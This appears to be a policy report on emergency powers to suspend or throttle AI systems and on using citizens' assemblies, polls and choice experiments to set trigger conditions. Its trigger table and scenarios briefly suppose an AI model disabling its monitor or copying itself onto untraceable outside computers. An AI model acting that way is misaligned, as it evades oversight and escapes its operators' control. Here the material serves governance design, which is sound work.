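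A capability trigger takes effect before anyone is hurt, but it also applies to systems that do a lot of good. Smith's example is a security flaw that OpenAI's tools found in October in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is behind 70% of websites. A model needs much the same skill to find such a flaw whether its user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. So a capability trigger may be better suited to restricting who can use a model than to suspending it for everyone.

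**Estimated probability of harm.** Sobel's clause comes closest to using this as a trigger. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a compromise of important computer systems carried a "reasonable likelihood" of large-scale disruption, severe harm to human life or serious damage to national security. Such a trigger can cover dangers nobody has listed, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever makes the estimate. This is because one adviser may put the probability at 2% and another at 20%, and neither can easily show that the other is wrong.

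The clause limits that power to cases where a compromise has already taken place and an AI system in use has contributed to it. It is therefore narrower than some of its supporters suggest. A system still in development, which neither the public nor essential services can use, would not meet the definition of an emergency, though Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, told followers on X that the clause would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. Under the American bill, the Secretary may give an order only after finding that an incident has occurred. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but in the text that phrase applies only to what companies must be technically able to do.

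A mandate can combine these triggers. It might let officials throttle a system if tests show a dangerous capability, suspend it if it then enters someone else's computers, and close a data centre only if lives are in danger and the milder measures have failed.

### What the public decides and what the certifier finds

Each kind of trigger raises a question about values, which an assembly can answer in advance, and a question of fact, which the certifier has to answer when a possible emergency arises.

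| Trigger | Question for the public | Finding for the certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | How many deaths should permit a suspension? | Did this system cause the deaths? |
| Observed behaviour | May officials suspend a system that disabled its monitor but hurt nobody? | Did the system disable the monitor, or did the monitor fail? |
| Capability | May officials restrict a model because of what a criminal could do with it? | How much would the model help a criminal who lacks expertise? |
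| Estimated probability | How likely must a disaster be before clinics lose a service? | How likely is it on the present evidence? |

Both current proposals leave some of the value questions to the certifier. A minister who decides that a 5% chance of disaster is a "reasonable likelihood" is both estimating a risk and deciding how much risk the country should bear, but can present the whole decision as a technical finding. The American requirement that an order be "proportionate" leaves similar room for judgment. An assembly could reduce that room by giving a number, or at least by judging a few cases on either side of the line. How participants judge such cases is a matter for scenario-based consultation.

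In both proposals, the official who gives the order is also the certifier. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine whether an incident had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and then decide how to respond. A company would have 48 hours to ask the same Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary had not answered within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders.

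Sobel's clause has stronger checks in some respects. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. In some cases an operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation. But these checks, like the American ones, mainly guard against unjustified shutdowns. Neither text gives citizens a way to challenge an official who sees that the trigger condition is met and does nothing.

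The American bill would also make it hard for an assembly to revise the triggers. Homeland Security would make yearly updates to the definitions of the companies and systems the bill covers, but not to the definition of an incident, which contains the thresholds of ten deaths and $100 million. Changing those numbers would take another act of Congress.

### How likely must the danger be?

Suppose officials suspect that a model is about to cause a disaster. Let p be the probability that they are right, H the harm the disaster would do, C the cost of the measure, and e its effectiveness, meaning the share of the expected harm that it would prevent. If they do nothing, the expected loss is p × H. If they act, they pay C for certain and still face whatever harm the measure fails to prevent, so the expected loss is C + (1 − e) × p × H. Acting is better when

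C + (1 − e) × p × H < p × H, which simplifies to p × e × H > C.

The probability at which acting starts to be worthwhile is therefore

p* = C / (e × H).

Suppose suspending the model would do 2 units of harm, the disaster would do 100, and the suspension has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster. The threshold probability is then p* = 2 / (0.5 × 100) = 4%. Officials should suspend the model if they think the chance of disaster is above 4%, even if the disaster probably won't happen.

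That conclusion is easier to judge as a count of mistakes. If officials ordered 100 suspensions on evidence of exactly this strength, 96 would be needless, and the other four would respond to real dangers but prevent only two of them. An assembly can say whether it would accept 48 needless suspensions for every disaster prevented, without having to choose a percentage.

Effectiveness matters as much as harm. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. If he is right and e is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the threshold in the example rises from 4% to 40%. He also warns that companies might do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety, so having the power could harm everyone even if no official ever used it.

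Officials rarely observe p directly, so they have to estimate it from an alarm. That estimate depends on how common dangerous systems are to begin with. Suppose an alarm goes off in 90% of dangerous cases and 5% of safe ones, and 1% of the systems it monitors are dangerous. Among 10,000 systems, the 100 dangerous ones set off 90 alarms and the 9,900 safe ones set off 495. So 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are genuine. That is well above the 4% threshold, so suspension is justified.

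If only 0.1% of the systems are dangerous, there are 10 dangerous systems and 9 genuine alarms, against roughly 500 false ones. A system that sets off the alarm then has about a 1.8% chance of being dangerous, which is no longer enough to justify suspension. The alarm justifies suspension only if the starting probability, meaning the chance that a system is dangerous before it is tested, is above about 0.23%. For a kind of accident that has never happened, nobody can tell with confidence whether it is, so two honest certifiers could reach opposite decisions about the same alarm. If a mandate makes the alarm itself the trigger, its drafters have implicitly assumed that the starting probability is high enough, and an assembly should hear what figure they assumed.

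A milder measure may be justified when suspension is not. Suppose throttling costs 0.2 and prevents a fifth of the expected harm. Its threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 × 100) = 1%, so the 1.8% alarm would justify it. Having this option also raises the threshold for suspension. The formula compares each measure with doing nothing, but officials should choose the one with the largest net benefit, p × e × H − C. With these numbers, throttling does better than suspension until the probability of danger reaches 6%. An assembly asked only about suspension will therefore set a lower threshold than it would if it knew about throttling.

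### What the formula leaves out

The calculation measures all losses in the same unit, so enough inconvenience can outweigh a death. Some losses are also irreversible. If a model copies itself onto computers that nobody can trace, officials may never get another chance to stop it, whereas they can lift a needless suspension the next day and try to compensate the people it hurt. A short suspension may therefore be worth ordering even below the threshold, because officials can still choose what to do after investigators learn more. But lifting the suspension won't help a patient who died on the first day, and the suspension may not stay short if officials keep renewing it while they wait for better evidence.

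A single figure for C also doesn't show who bears the burden. Suppose two suspensions each have a C of 2, but one takes a little from millions of office workers and the other falls entirely on a few hundred patients. They count equally in the formula. Compensation would spread the burden more fairly. The High Court could order it under Sobel's clause, but the American bill doesn't provide for it. Standing powers also have less visible losers. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. If new powers led to more delays and withheld releases, British users would lose out even if no official had shut anything down.

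Rights are even harder to include in the calculation. A company has a claim to a fair hearing even when a hearing would delay a useful order, and an official should not be able to silence a critic's AI service just because the calculation favours doing so. An assembly can handle this by excluding some actions from the calculation. For example, it might forbid orders that single out a company for its political views and apply the threshold only to the remaining orders.

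### When to lift a measure

People need to say what would end a measure as well as what would start it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, gives conditions only for ending one. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

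An emergency mandate lets developers carry on until a certifier finds that a trigger condition has been met, whereas the statement reverses the burden of proof by barring them from starting until both conditions hold. This gives the public a veto even if the scientists agree that the project is safe, but the statement does not specify how anyone would know that the public had lifted it. A bare majority in a poll and a large majority in an assembly that had heard the evidence would both be a kind of public support, but the poll and the assembly could reach opposite conclusions. It would help to ask an assembly what it would count as buy-in before any developer has a product awaiting approval.

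Public agreement is a reasonable condition for ending a general moratorium, which might last for years, but a bad one for ending a three-day suspension, because clinics would stay cut off while somebody organised a vote. A technical finding should be enough to end a short measure. Under Sobel's clause, for example, data centres could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent a repeat.

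## Choosing who deliberates, and what AI citizens' panels have shown

Once organisers have settled which measures and triggers people should judge, they still have to decide how many people to ask, for how long, and how to recruit them. Small groups that meet for days are good at arguing over exceptions and wording, while large samples give better evidence of what the whole population would accept. An emergency mandate needs both, so organisers will probably have to combine the two formats.

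### Six formats

The figures in this table are rough orders of magnitude, and local versions vary widely.

| Format | Typical size | Duration | Typical cost | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 12–25 people | 2–5 days | Tens of thousands of dollars | Testing one narrow question, such as a single trigger |
| Citizens' assembly | 40–150 | Four days to several months of weekends | Hundreds of thousands to several million | Writing the mandate, with its limits and exceptions |
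| Deliberative poll | 200–1,500 | 1–3 days | Hundreds of thousands, less if online | Measuring support for fixed options after discussion |
| Mass online consultation | Thousands to millions | Minutes per person, over several weeks | Low per person, plus the cost of analysis | Finding concerns and cases that organisers missed |
| Standing panel | 20–100 | Terms of one or two years | A recurring yearly budget | Revising triggers and reviewing how officials used them |
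| Global assembly | 100 or more, plus local meetings | Several months | Millions | Measures that affect people in many countries |

A citizens' jury works like a small assembly with a narrower task. Before an assembly spends a weekend on triggers for emergency measures, a jury could show cheaply, for example, that people understand "unauthorised access" in three different ways. A deliberative poll could later put the assembly's finished clauses to a much larger sample, though participants would choose among options rather than redraft them.

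Members of a standing panel, such as the two-year council that Frazier proposes, are already briefed when something goes wrong. But they spend a long time among officials, experts and company representatives, and may come to think like them. A company or campaign group can fill an open online consultation with its supporters, so this format is a poor way to measure support. It is still a good way to learn specific facts, such as that a rural clinic relies on a particular model for translation.

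Members' fees are a small part of the cost of a citizens' panel. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, a 2024 report from Belgium's presidency of the EU Council, describes a national panel whose 60 members were each due €320, or €19,200 in all. The organisers also paid for meals, childcare, hotel rooms, and interpreters so everyone could speak their own language. A global assembly needs far more travel and interpreting.

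### Drawing lots twice

Selection by lot usually involves two draws. Organisers first send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. From the people who accept, they then draw a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. Setting a target for each of these traits is called stratification.

For the Belgian panel, a research company sent letters to 16,200 addresses from a commercial database of three million residents. The database covered about a quarter of the population, so most people in Belgium had no chance of receiving a letter. The company sent half the letters to people in less favourable economic circumstances, because they volunteer less often. In total, 1,170 people, or 7.2%, volunteered.

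The organisers also deliberately over-represented young people. They reserved a third of the places for people aged roughly 16 to 25, partly because under-16s had no voice in the process. This is defensible, but it means that a simple count of the panel's votes would not be a good estimate of Belgian opinion.

A Swiss assembly shows how much the pool of potential members can shrink before an assembly meets. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) reports on four days of deliberation that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The centre wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177, or 2.5% of those invited, said they were willing and able to attend. The organisers drew 40 members from those 177.

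The volunteers were more likely than survey respondents as a whole to have a degree (49% compared with 44%) and less likely to place themselves on the right of the political scale (7% compared with 11%). Stratification raised the right's share of the assembly only to 8%, but it lowered the share of members with a degree to 37.5%, below the figure for all respondents.

Organisers can correct only for traits they measure and set targets for. The Swiss targets covered canton, sex, education, age and political orientation, but not attitudes to AI. People who fear AI, or perhaps those who enjoy using it, may be more willing than others to give up two weekends to discuss it. For an emergency mandate, organisers should probably also ask about appetite for risk, trust in government and dependence on AI at work, though they would still have no answers from the 6,266 people who never replied.

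### What a vote among 40 people can tell

Suppose an organiser draws n people at random and a share p of them would permit a certain measure. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error for a result near 50% is about 15 percentage points with 40 people, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000. So if the public were evenly divided, samples of 40 would typically show support anywhere between 35% and 65%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people.

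If the public were evenly split on a measure, a randomly selected assembly of 40 people would still have about a 13% chance of producing at least 24 votes in favour. An assembly therefore needs a larger majority than 24 to 16 if it wants people outside it to take its verdict seriously.

The assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, required 80% support to pass a recommendation. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), 29 residents met over three weekends in spring and passed 35 recommendations. With 29 voters, 80% means at least 24 votes. If the public were evenly split, a random group of 29 would reach that about three times in 10,000. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments failed with 79%, one vote short if everyone voted.

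In an emergency mandate, such a high bar can leave officials with less power if six of 29 members block a clause that permits a shutdown, or with more if six block a clause that limits shutdowns to three days. Before choosing the majority a clause needs, organisers should therefore decide what happens if it fails. Also listing proposals with between 50% and 80% support, as Snohomish did under the label "broad support", at least lets readers see what a minority blocked.

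The formula also assumes that each person answers independently, but members of an assembly are supposed to influence one another. If one persuasive member wins over a table of eight, their eight votes provide much less evidence than eight independent votes would. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ measures how alike its members' answers are. With 40 people at tables of eight and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.4. The assembly then gives about as much information as 17 independent people, and the margin grows from 15 points to 24.

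Even this correction doesn't go far enough, because every table hears the same witnesses and reads the same briefing. If a witness misleads the members, adding more of them won't help. A better test would be to run two or three separate assemblies on the same question, with different facilitators and speakers, and see which triggers they all accept. In a deliberative poll, members' answers are nearly independent in the survey taken before the discussion, but not in the one taken afterwards.

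### What the panels have said about stopping AI

Organisers in several countries have brought ordinary people together to discuss AI. None of these panels appears to have written a trigger condition for an emergency AI measure, and most were answering questions that gave them little reason to.

The Belgian panel came fairly close to saying when an emergency AI measure would be justified. It met over three weekends between February and April 2024 and approved nine messages on subjects such as jobs, deepfakes and Europe's position in the world. One of its "avenues to explore" was a power to force companies to remove AI systems from the European market if they misused the technology or broke European rules. The panel therefore named a measure and the grounds for it, but "misuse" could mean anything from a forged photograph to an attack on a power grid. It also did not say who would decide, on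 what evidence, or for how long a system would stay off the market.

The panel also wanted Europe to draw a "red line" around values such as privacy and transparency that foreign companies would have to respect. People who worry about catastrophic risks usually use the phrase for dangerous behaviour or capabilities that developers must never allow. More practically for emergencies, the panel asked that every profession keep enough basic knowledge to take over from AI systems if they fail, for example in a cyberattack. If people can do the work without the model, suspending it does less harm, so officials can justify a suspension at a lower probability of disaster.

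The organisers had steered the panel away from specific rules. They asked for a vision of how AI might develop in Europe, and left out technical explanations because the details could soon be out of date. This made sense for a panel advising on the next five years, but members who have not heard how AI systems fail can hardly write a condition for triggering emergency measures.

In Switzerland, the members chose their own issues. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a label for work made by humans, and a task force against cybercrime. None concerns a pause, a shutdown or a trigger condition. Yet in the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members shared some of that concern, since they ask in their preamble for limits on AI's power to make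 decisions by itself. They may have thought an emergency unlikely or not known what to propose, but finding out would have required asking them about shutdowns.

The survey also helps with choosing who should certify an emergency. It found that 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, while 42% trusted Swiss authorities and 10% trusted technology companies. Respondents might trust a university to develop AI but not to declare an emergency, and a survey sent out by a university may attract people who already like universities. Even so, the 47-point gap between universities and technology companies is a strong reason not to let a company certify its own emergencies.

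### The nearest thing to a trigger

A proposal in Snohomish looks most like a trigger condition. One group wanted the county to stop using any AI system that an audit found to have an error rate above 15%. Other members thought that was too lenient and suggested a limit closer to 5%. KNKX does not report whether either version passed, and both covered only the county's own use of AI. But the proposal specified a measure, the audit finding that would trigger it and a numerical threshold, and residents with no special training could argue about all three.

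The example also shows why a single limit on error rates is rarely enough. The county uses an AI tool called Cora to help emergency operators decide what to ask callers. A 5% error rate might be tolerable in a program that drafts routine emails but not in one used for heart attack calls. The assembly's proposed oversight board, made up of technical experts, residents and county staff, could set different limits for different uses. One member wanted the board to classify every system by risk and devise a strategy for auditing them, which would make it something like a standing certifier.

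The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents began the work, whereas KNKX counted 29. The members put in roughly 40 hours, according to the League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*. Facilitators kept them to matters that the county controls. One participant complained that the facilitators had dismissed her concerns about the environmental impact of data centres, and she and a few others wrote their own recommendations, which were included in an appendix. Organisers of an emergency panel will face similar disputes, because members may want to discuss whether anyone should build powerful AI at all. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* (2026) records that the Snohomish members presented their report to the county council on 8 July 2026. This was eight days before Hugging Face disclosed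 the break-in.

Project Save the World, a Canadian peace group, ran an "AI Risk Inquiry" whose participants studied the subject for five weeks. They agreed that developers should ideally stop until they could design AI to put human wellbeing first, but called this unrealistic because people already use AI in important projects. They also endorsed "red lines" proposed at the United Nations as a starting point for law, while noting that the text was vague about what it would forbid. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) does not explain how the group chose the participants, so their conclusions are not good evidence of what a random sample would think. The participants also described what would end a pause but named no event that should start one.

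### Panels run for companies and online

Companies have consulted more people than governments have, mostly about how their products should behave. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes Meta's Community Forum on Generative AI, a deliberative poll in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered what AI chatbots should be able to do and how they should interact with people. An earlier Meta forum, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality, according to Landemore. Kris Rose, who worked on the programme at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has since grown into a joint effort by several companies. These forums show that organisers can run structured discussions across many countries at once. But the sponsor chooses the topic, and a company has little reason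 to ask when a government should switch off its product.

*Let's give people power over AI*, by Tennison and Davies, explains that Britain's People's Panel on AI was meant to give people outside a privileged few a say in how workplaces and communities use AI. Taiwan's 2024 online assembly was about false and fraudulent content on the internet. Both dealt with everyday uses of AI rather than emergencies.

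In vTaiwan's *Recursive Public*, an earlier online project that included Taiwan, participants voted on statements about AI. On the global agenda, at least 90% agreed on 171 of 389 statements. In the Taiwanese part, on how AI should handle topics that involve both human rights and local cultural or legal differences, agreement reached 90% on only two of 75 statements. Different people took part, so the comparison is loose, but organisers should not assume that people who agree AI must be safe will also agree on when to suspend it.

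More panels are on the way. Rose mentions the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and the online programme Engaged California. A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly, launched in New York in September 2024 and backed by Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others, planned to start work on AI in early 2026 (Patel and Wilson, 2025, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*). The idea draws on interviews and workshops from 2024, which Davies turned into design options in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*. In September 2026 the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give such assemblies a place in international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies. Its organisers could easily add a question about shutdowns.

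### Panels and polls on the speed of AI

Members of both the Belgian and Swiss panels reported a more favourable view of AI by the end. On a five-point scale, the Belgian members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. These changes illustrate Lafont's objection that briefed members stop resembling the public.

It is less clear what changed their minds. The Belgian panel began with demonstrations of 15 AI applications, and the head speaker in Switzerland came from the AI centre that organised the assembly. The Swiss members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people cannot easily notice what a briefing leaves out. Neither panel had a comparison group that heard different speakers. An assembly on emergency measures should hear both from people who have investigated AI failures and from people who would lose a service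 in a shutdown, because either group alone could shift the thresholds a long way.

Polls of the general public show more pessimism. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered American voters, half said that AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The sponsor was a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so the poll's wording deserves some suspicion. But its result is a little below the range that Hendrix found in other polls.

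The European panels also noticed how fast AI was developing, but neither asked developers to slow down. The Swiss members wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and urged politicians to act without delay. The Belgian members wanted the European Union to make decisions faster and invest more so that its own AI could compete.

Part of the difference may be geographical. Slowing down is less attractive in places that already depend on other countries' AI, and the Belgian members worried a good deal about that dependence. But "too fast" is also ambiguous. A voter who chooses it may want AI development to slow down or the government to act faster. Unless a poll separates the two, officials cannot use it to judge whether the public would support halting a training run.

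The voters in Gold's poll also ranked AI last of 13 issues. They may believe that AI is moving too fast and still pay it little attention. If so, few of them will read a mandate when an assembly publishes it.

### A board with a definite question

Unlike most AI panels, the Cambridge review board of 1976 had a specific dispute to settle. The mayor feared a plague, and leading scientists were publicly arguing both sides. The board had to decide whether Harvard could go ahead with its DNA laboratory and with what precautions. It allowed the research, subject to safeguards.

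The group was probably not a representative sample. Observer lists a former mayor, the nurse, the nun and the engineer among its members, which looks more like a balanced choice of residents than the result of a lottery. Its authority depended on how carefully it weighed the evidence. A modern organiser could keep the definite question and choose the members by lottery.

The board's safeguards closely resembled those of the scientists who had met at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The residents' agreement still gave the safeguards a kind of support that the scientists could not have supplied, because the residents had heard experts disagree, had to decide whom to believe, and would have to live near the laboratory. Their agreement also suggests that lay people can judge a technical risk competently if they have months to do it and a concrete proposal to consider.

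Observer goes further and credits the clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. That may be partly right, since companies like to know what the law will require. But Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were already there, and we can't tell from one city how much the rules contributed.

### Landemore's three tiers

All of these panels took weeks or months to consult a few dozen or a few thousand people. In August 2026 Landemore proposed a way to consult a large part of humanity much sooner, using three tiers that would run at different speeds.

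In the first tier, AI models would ask people around the world what they want the technology to do and what it should never be allowed to do. Within months, the models would combine the answers into a draft "constitution", broken down by region so that disagreements stayed visible. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. In the third, countries would hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the earlier drafts.

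The first tier would need the reach of the big AI companies. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and no government can talk to that many people at once. Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users across 159 countries in one week.

The obvious objection is that the companies would run a consultation about how the world should restrain them. They could influence the result by how they word the questions, whom they ask, and how their models summarise the answers. Landemore raises much of this herself. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. She suggests having several models debate the draft to produce a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies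 would still control the models.

Landemore's main reply is that the first draft would be provisional. Many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them without throwing them away. The slower tiers would correct the AI draft in the same way. This is reasonable if the slower tiers happen. If they run out of money or political support, the companies' draft could become the standard text because it is the only one. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly partly to prevent the companies from owning the process.

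The conflict of interest is greater for emergency measures, because the companies would be asking when someone may shut down their products. An independent body could reduce it by writing the questions, drawing the sample, holding the original answers and publishing them for others to analyse, leaving the companies only to deliver the questions. It should also check the summaries by hand, because they might omit an important detail of an emergency mandate, such as an exemption for hospitals. When the Belgian organisers had an OpenAI model summarise some of their panel's discussions, the summaries largely matched the facilitators' notes but occasionally missed details.

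A consultation that reaches people through chatbots would also miss those who do not use AI. They made up 13% of respondents in the Swiss survey, and may well be the most willing to see a model switched off. Letters, telephone calls and local meetings could reach them, but would make the first tier slower and more expensive.

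## Using scenarios to find out what people would accept

Organisers need questions whose answers an official could act on, whether they use a chatbot or an assembly. Polls about pausing AI or the speed of its development are too general for this. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of 1,509 American adults, asked in the summer of 2025, favoured pausing the development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 40% of adults would halt "expert-level" AI until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, and another 17% would never allow it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that American voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they were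 offered.

A scenario-based consultation asks people to imagine being an official who must decide whether to wait after receiving one unconfirmed report that a model has escaped. Organisers then change the facts gradually to find out at what point people's answers change.

### Drafting the cases

People who disagree about AI should write the scenarios together, for the same reason that an assembly should hear from opposed speakers. Any drafter can object that a sentence is implausible or slanted. If the drafters can't agree on a fact, such as how often a confirmed report turns out to be wrong, participants should see both estimates.

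Experts who share a profession may not notice a slant in the scenarios. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public leaned slightly towards governments discouraging AI systems that have experiences of their own, while AI researchers leaned against it. So the drafters should also test the scenarios on ordinary people.

A base case might read: "A monitoring tool reports that an AI model has copied itself onto computers outside the company that runs it. The report is unconfirmed, and nobody has been hurt. Should the government be allowed to suspend the model for three days if this would force 200 clinics to go back to paper records?" The drafters then write versions that each differ from the base case in one feature.

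| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | One unconfirmed report; a second alarm from a separate tool; independent confirmation |
| Harm so far | None; a service outage; deaths |
| Reversibility | Service returns within hours; service returns after weeks |
| Who decides | A minister; an independent body; the company |
| Rival countries | They follow the same rule; they do not |

The last feature matters because people may support a restriction only if others accept it too. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that some conservative American men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. If a scenario left out rival countries, each participant would have to guess whether those countries had accepted the restriction.

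Only one detail of a scenario should change between the versions shown to an assembly. If the second version adds both firmer evidence and a death, nobody can tell which of them raised support. Combining answers afterwards causes a similar problem. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for banning advanced AI by averaging three answers on a seven-point scale, about bans on AI smarter than humans, very large data centres and sentient machines. Someone who strongly supports the data-centre ban and strongly rejects the other two scores 3, the same as someone who mildly disagrees with all three. The average is a reasonable measure of a general attitude, but an official can't use it to find out whether people would accept closing a data centre.

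### Vignettes and choice experiments

The versions in the table combine into 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 possible cases, too many for one person to judge. A *factorial vignette* study spreads them across a large sample of people. A vignette is a short description of an imaginary situation, and "factorial" means the researchers vary several features independently, usually by having a computer pick the version of each feature at random.

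Suppose 600 people judge six cases each. Of the 3,600 judgements, only about 33 cover each combination of features, but about 1,200 cover each of the three levels of evidence. Because the other features vary at random, they roughly balance out across those levels. If 45% support suspension in the unconfirmed cases and 65% in the confirmed ones, confirmation raises support by about 20 percentage points on average. Researchers can also check whether confirmation matters more when a measure is hard to reverse, which an assembly could not do by changing only one feature of a single base case.

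In a *discrete choice experiment*, people compare complete policies instead of judging one case. They see two or more side by side, pick the one they prefer, and repeat this with different features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which used the method to compare ethical principles for AI, traces it to econometrics and marketing. The assumption is that people pick whatever gives them the most utility, so their repeated choices reveal how much each feature matters to them. In a common version of the statistical model, each policy has a value V, the sum of the weights of its features, and the probability that someone picks policy A over policy B is

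P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)).

Suppose people's choices give independent confirmation a weight of 1.2 and each day of suspension a weight of −0.3. Policy A suspends a model for three days after confirmation, so its value is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Policy B suspends it for one day on an unconfirmed report, for a value of −0.3. The formula predicts that about 65% of people will pick A. Confirmation offsets four more days of suspension (1.2 ÷ 0.3), so people would find five days on confirmed evidence about as acceptable as one day on an unconfirmed report.

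If people have to choose between two shutdown policies, researchers can learn which one people prefer and what trade-offs they would make, but not whether they would accept either. Each choice should therefore include "neither", since people may dislike both.

### Judging twice

As in a deliberative poll, participants should judge the cases after the briefing and again after questioning the experts and talking in small groups. Both times they should answer alone and in private, and the wording should stay the same.

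Organisers should link each person's answers from before and after the discussion. Support might be 60 out of 100 both times even though 15 people had moved in each direction. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the discussion had no effect, when it had changed 30 people's minds.

People should give a reason for each vote, and those who dissent should say what would change their minds. Drafters can turn "I would accept this if hospitals were exempt" into a clause, but they can't do that with a bare "no". Interviewers can avoid causing confusion when they collect these reasons by keeping their questions simple. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) instructs interviewers to ask about one thing at a time and never to request a percentage.

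### The Dutch consultation of 2020

People who judge measures one at a time can approve every one that sounds useful without noticing their combined burden. *Participatory value evaluation* prevents this by making people choose a package of policies within a fixed limit. In *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) describe using it in the Netherlands during the first wave of COVID-19, when participants advised the government on which restrictions to relax between 20 May and 20 July 2020.

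The researchers offered participants eight options and showed them the projected effects of each on the healthcare system, on deaths among people under and over 70, on lasting physical and mental injuries, and on household incomes. Participants could choose any combination, or none, as long as it added no more than 50% to the pressure on healthcare. The researchers explained that the system could handle an increase of up to 25%, would be overstretched between 26% and 40%, and would be seriously overstretched above that. Participants then gave their reasons in writing and named any options they thought the government should rule out.

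Different people saw different projections. Some read that reopening "contact professions", such as hairdressing, would cause 200 more deaths among people over 70, while others read 400, 600 or 1,000. This let the researchers estimate how much each effect mattered to participants, as in a choice experiment. Some participants found the differing figures suspicious, so organisers should explain at the start why they differ.

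In *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020) studied the same subject with a choice experiment that described policies only by their effects. Such results can be applied to policies nobody has thought of yet, but they can't show that people object to a policy for reasons other than its effects, as many did in the larger consultation.

That consultation had two samples. A research company recruited a panel of 3,358 adults, chosen to match the population in age and sex. Another 26,293 people took part over six days in a version open to anyone. *Leaving the Smart Lock Down Together* (Mouter, Spruit and colleagues, 2020) gives the results for each sample. The table shows the percentage who recommended each option and the percentage who wanted it ruled out.

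| Option | Recommended, open | Recommended, panel | Ruled out, open | Ruled out, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen contact professions | 64 | 50 | 9 | 18 |
| Reopen other businesses, except hospitality | 51 | 42 | 9 | 15 |
| Allow contact with close family from other households | 44 | 46 | 15 | 19 |
| Let young people meet in small groups | 41 | 34 | 21 | 28 |
| Reopen hospitality and entertainment | 33 | 20 | 32 | 42 |
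| Allow visitors in care homes | 33 | 29 | 19 | 29 |
| Lift all restrictions for people with immunity | 9 | 17 | 47 | 41 |
| Lift all restrictions in the northern provinces | 5 | 8 | 53 | 49 |

The panel was more cautious. Its members chose packages that added an average of 28% to the pressure on healthcare, compared with 32% in the open version, and 10% of them wanted no relaxation at all, compared with 5%. The open sample was evenly split on reopening bars, restaurants and entertainment, while the panel opposed it by more than two to one, so the two samples would have led a minister to different conclusions. People keen for change have more reason to seek out an open consultation.

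Most people chose packages that added less pressure on healthcare than the 50% limit allowed. The researchers calculated that the best package for the population as a whole would reopen contact professions and other businesses and allow family contact, adding 32% to the pressure on healthcare. If the pressure and harm were at the high end of the projections, the best package would reopen only the contact professions.

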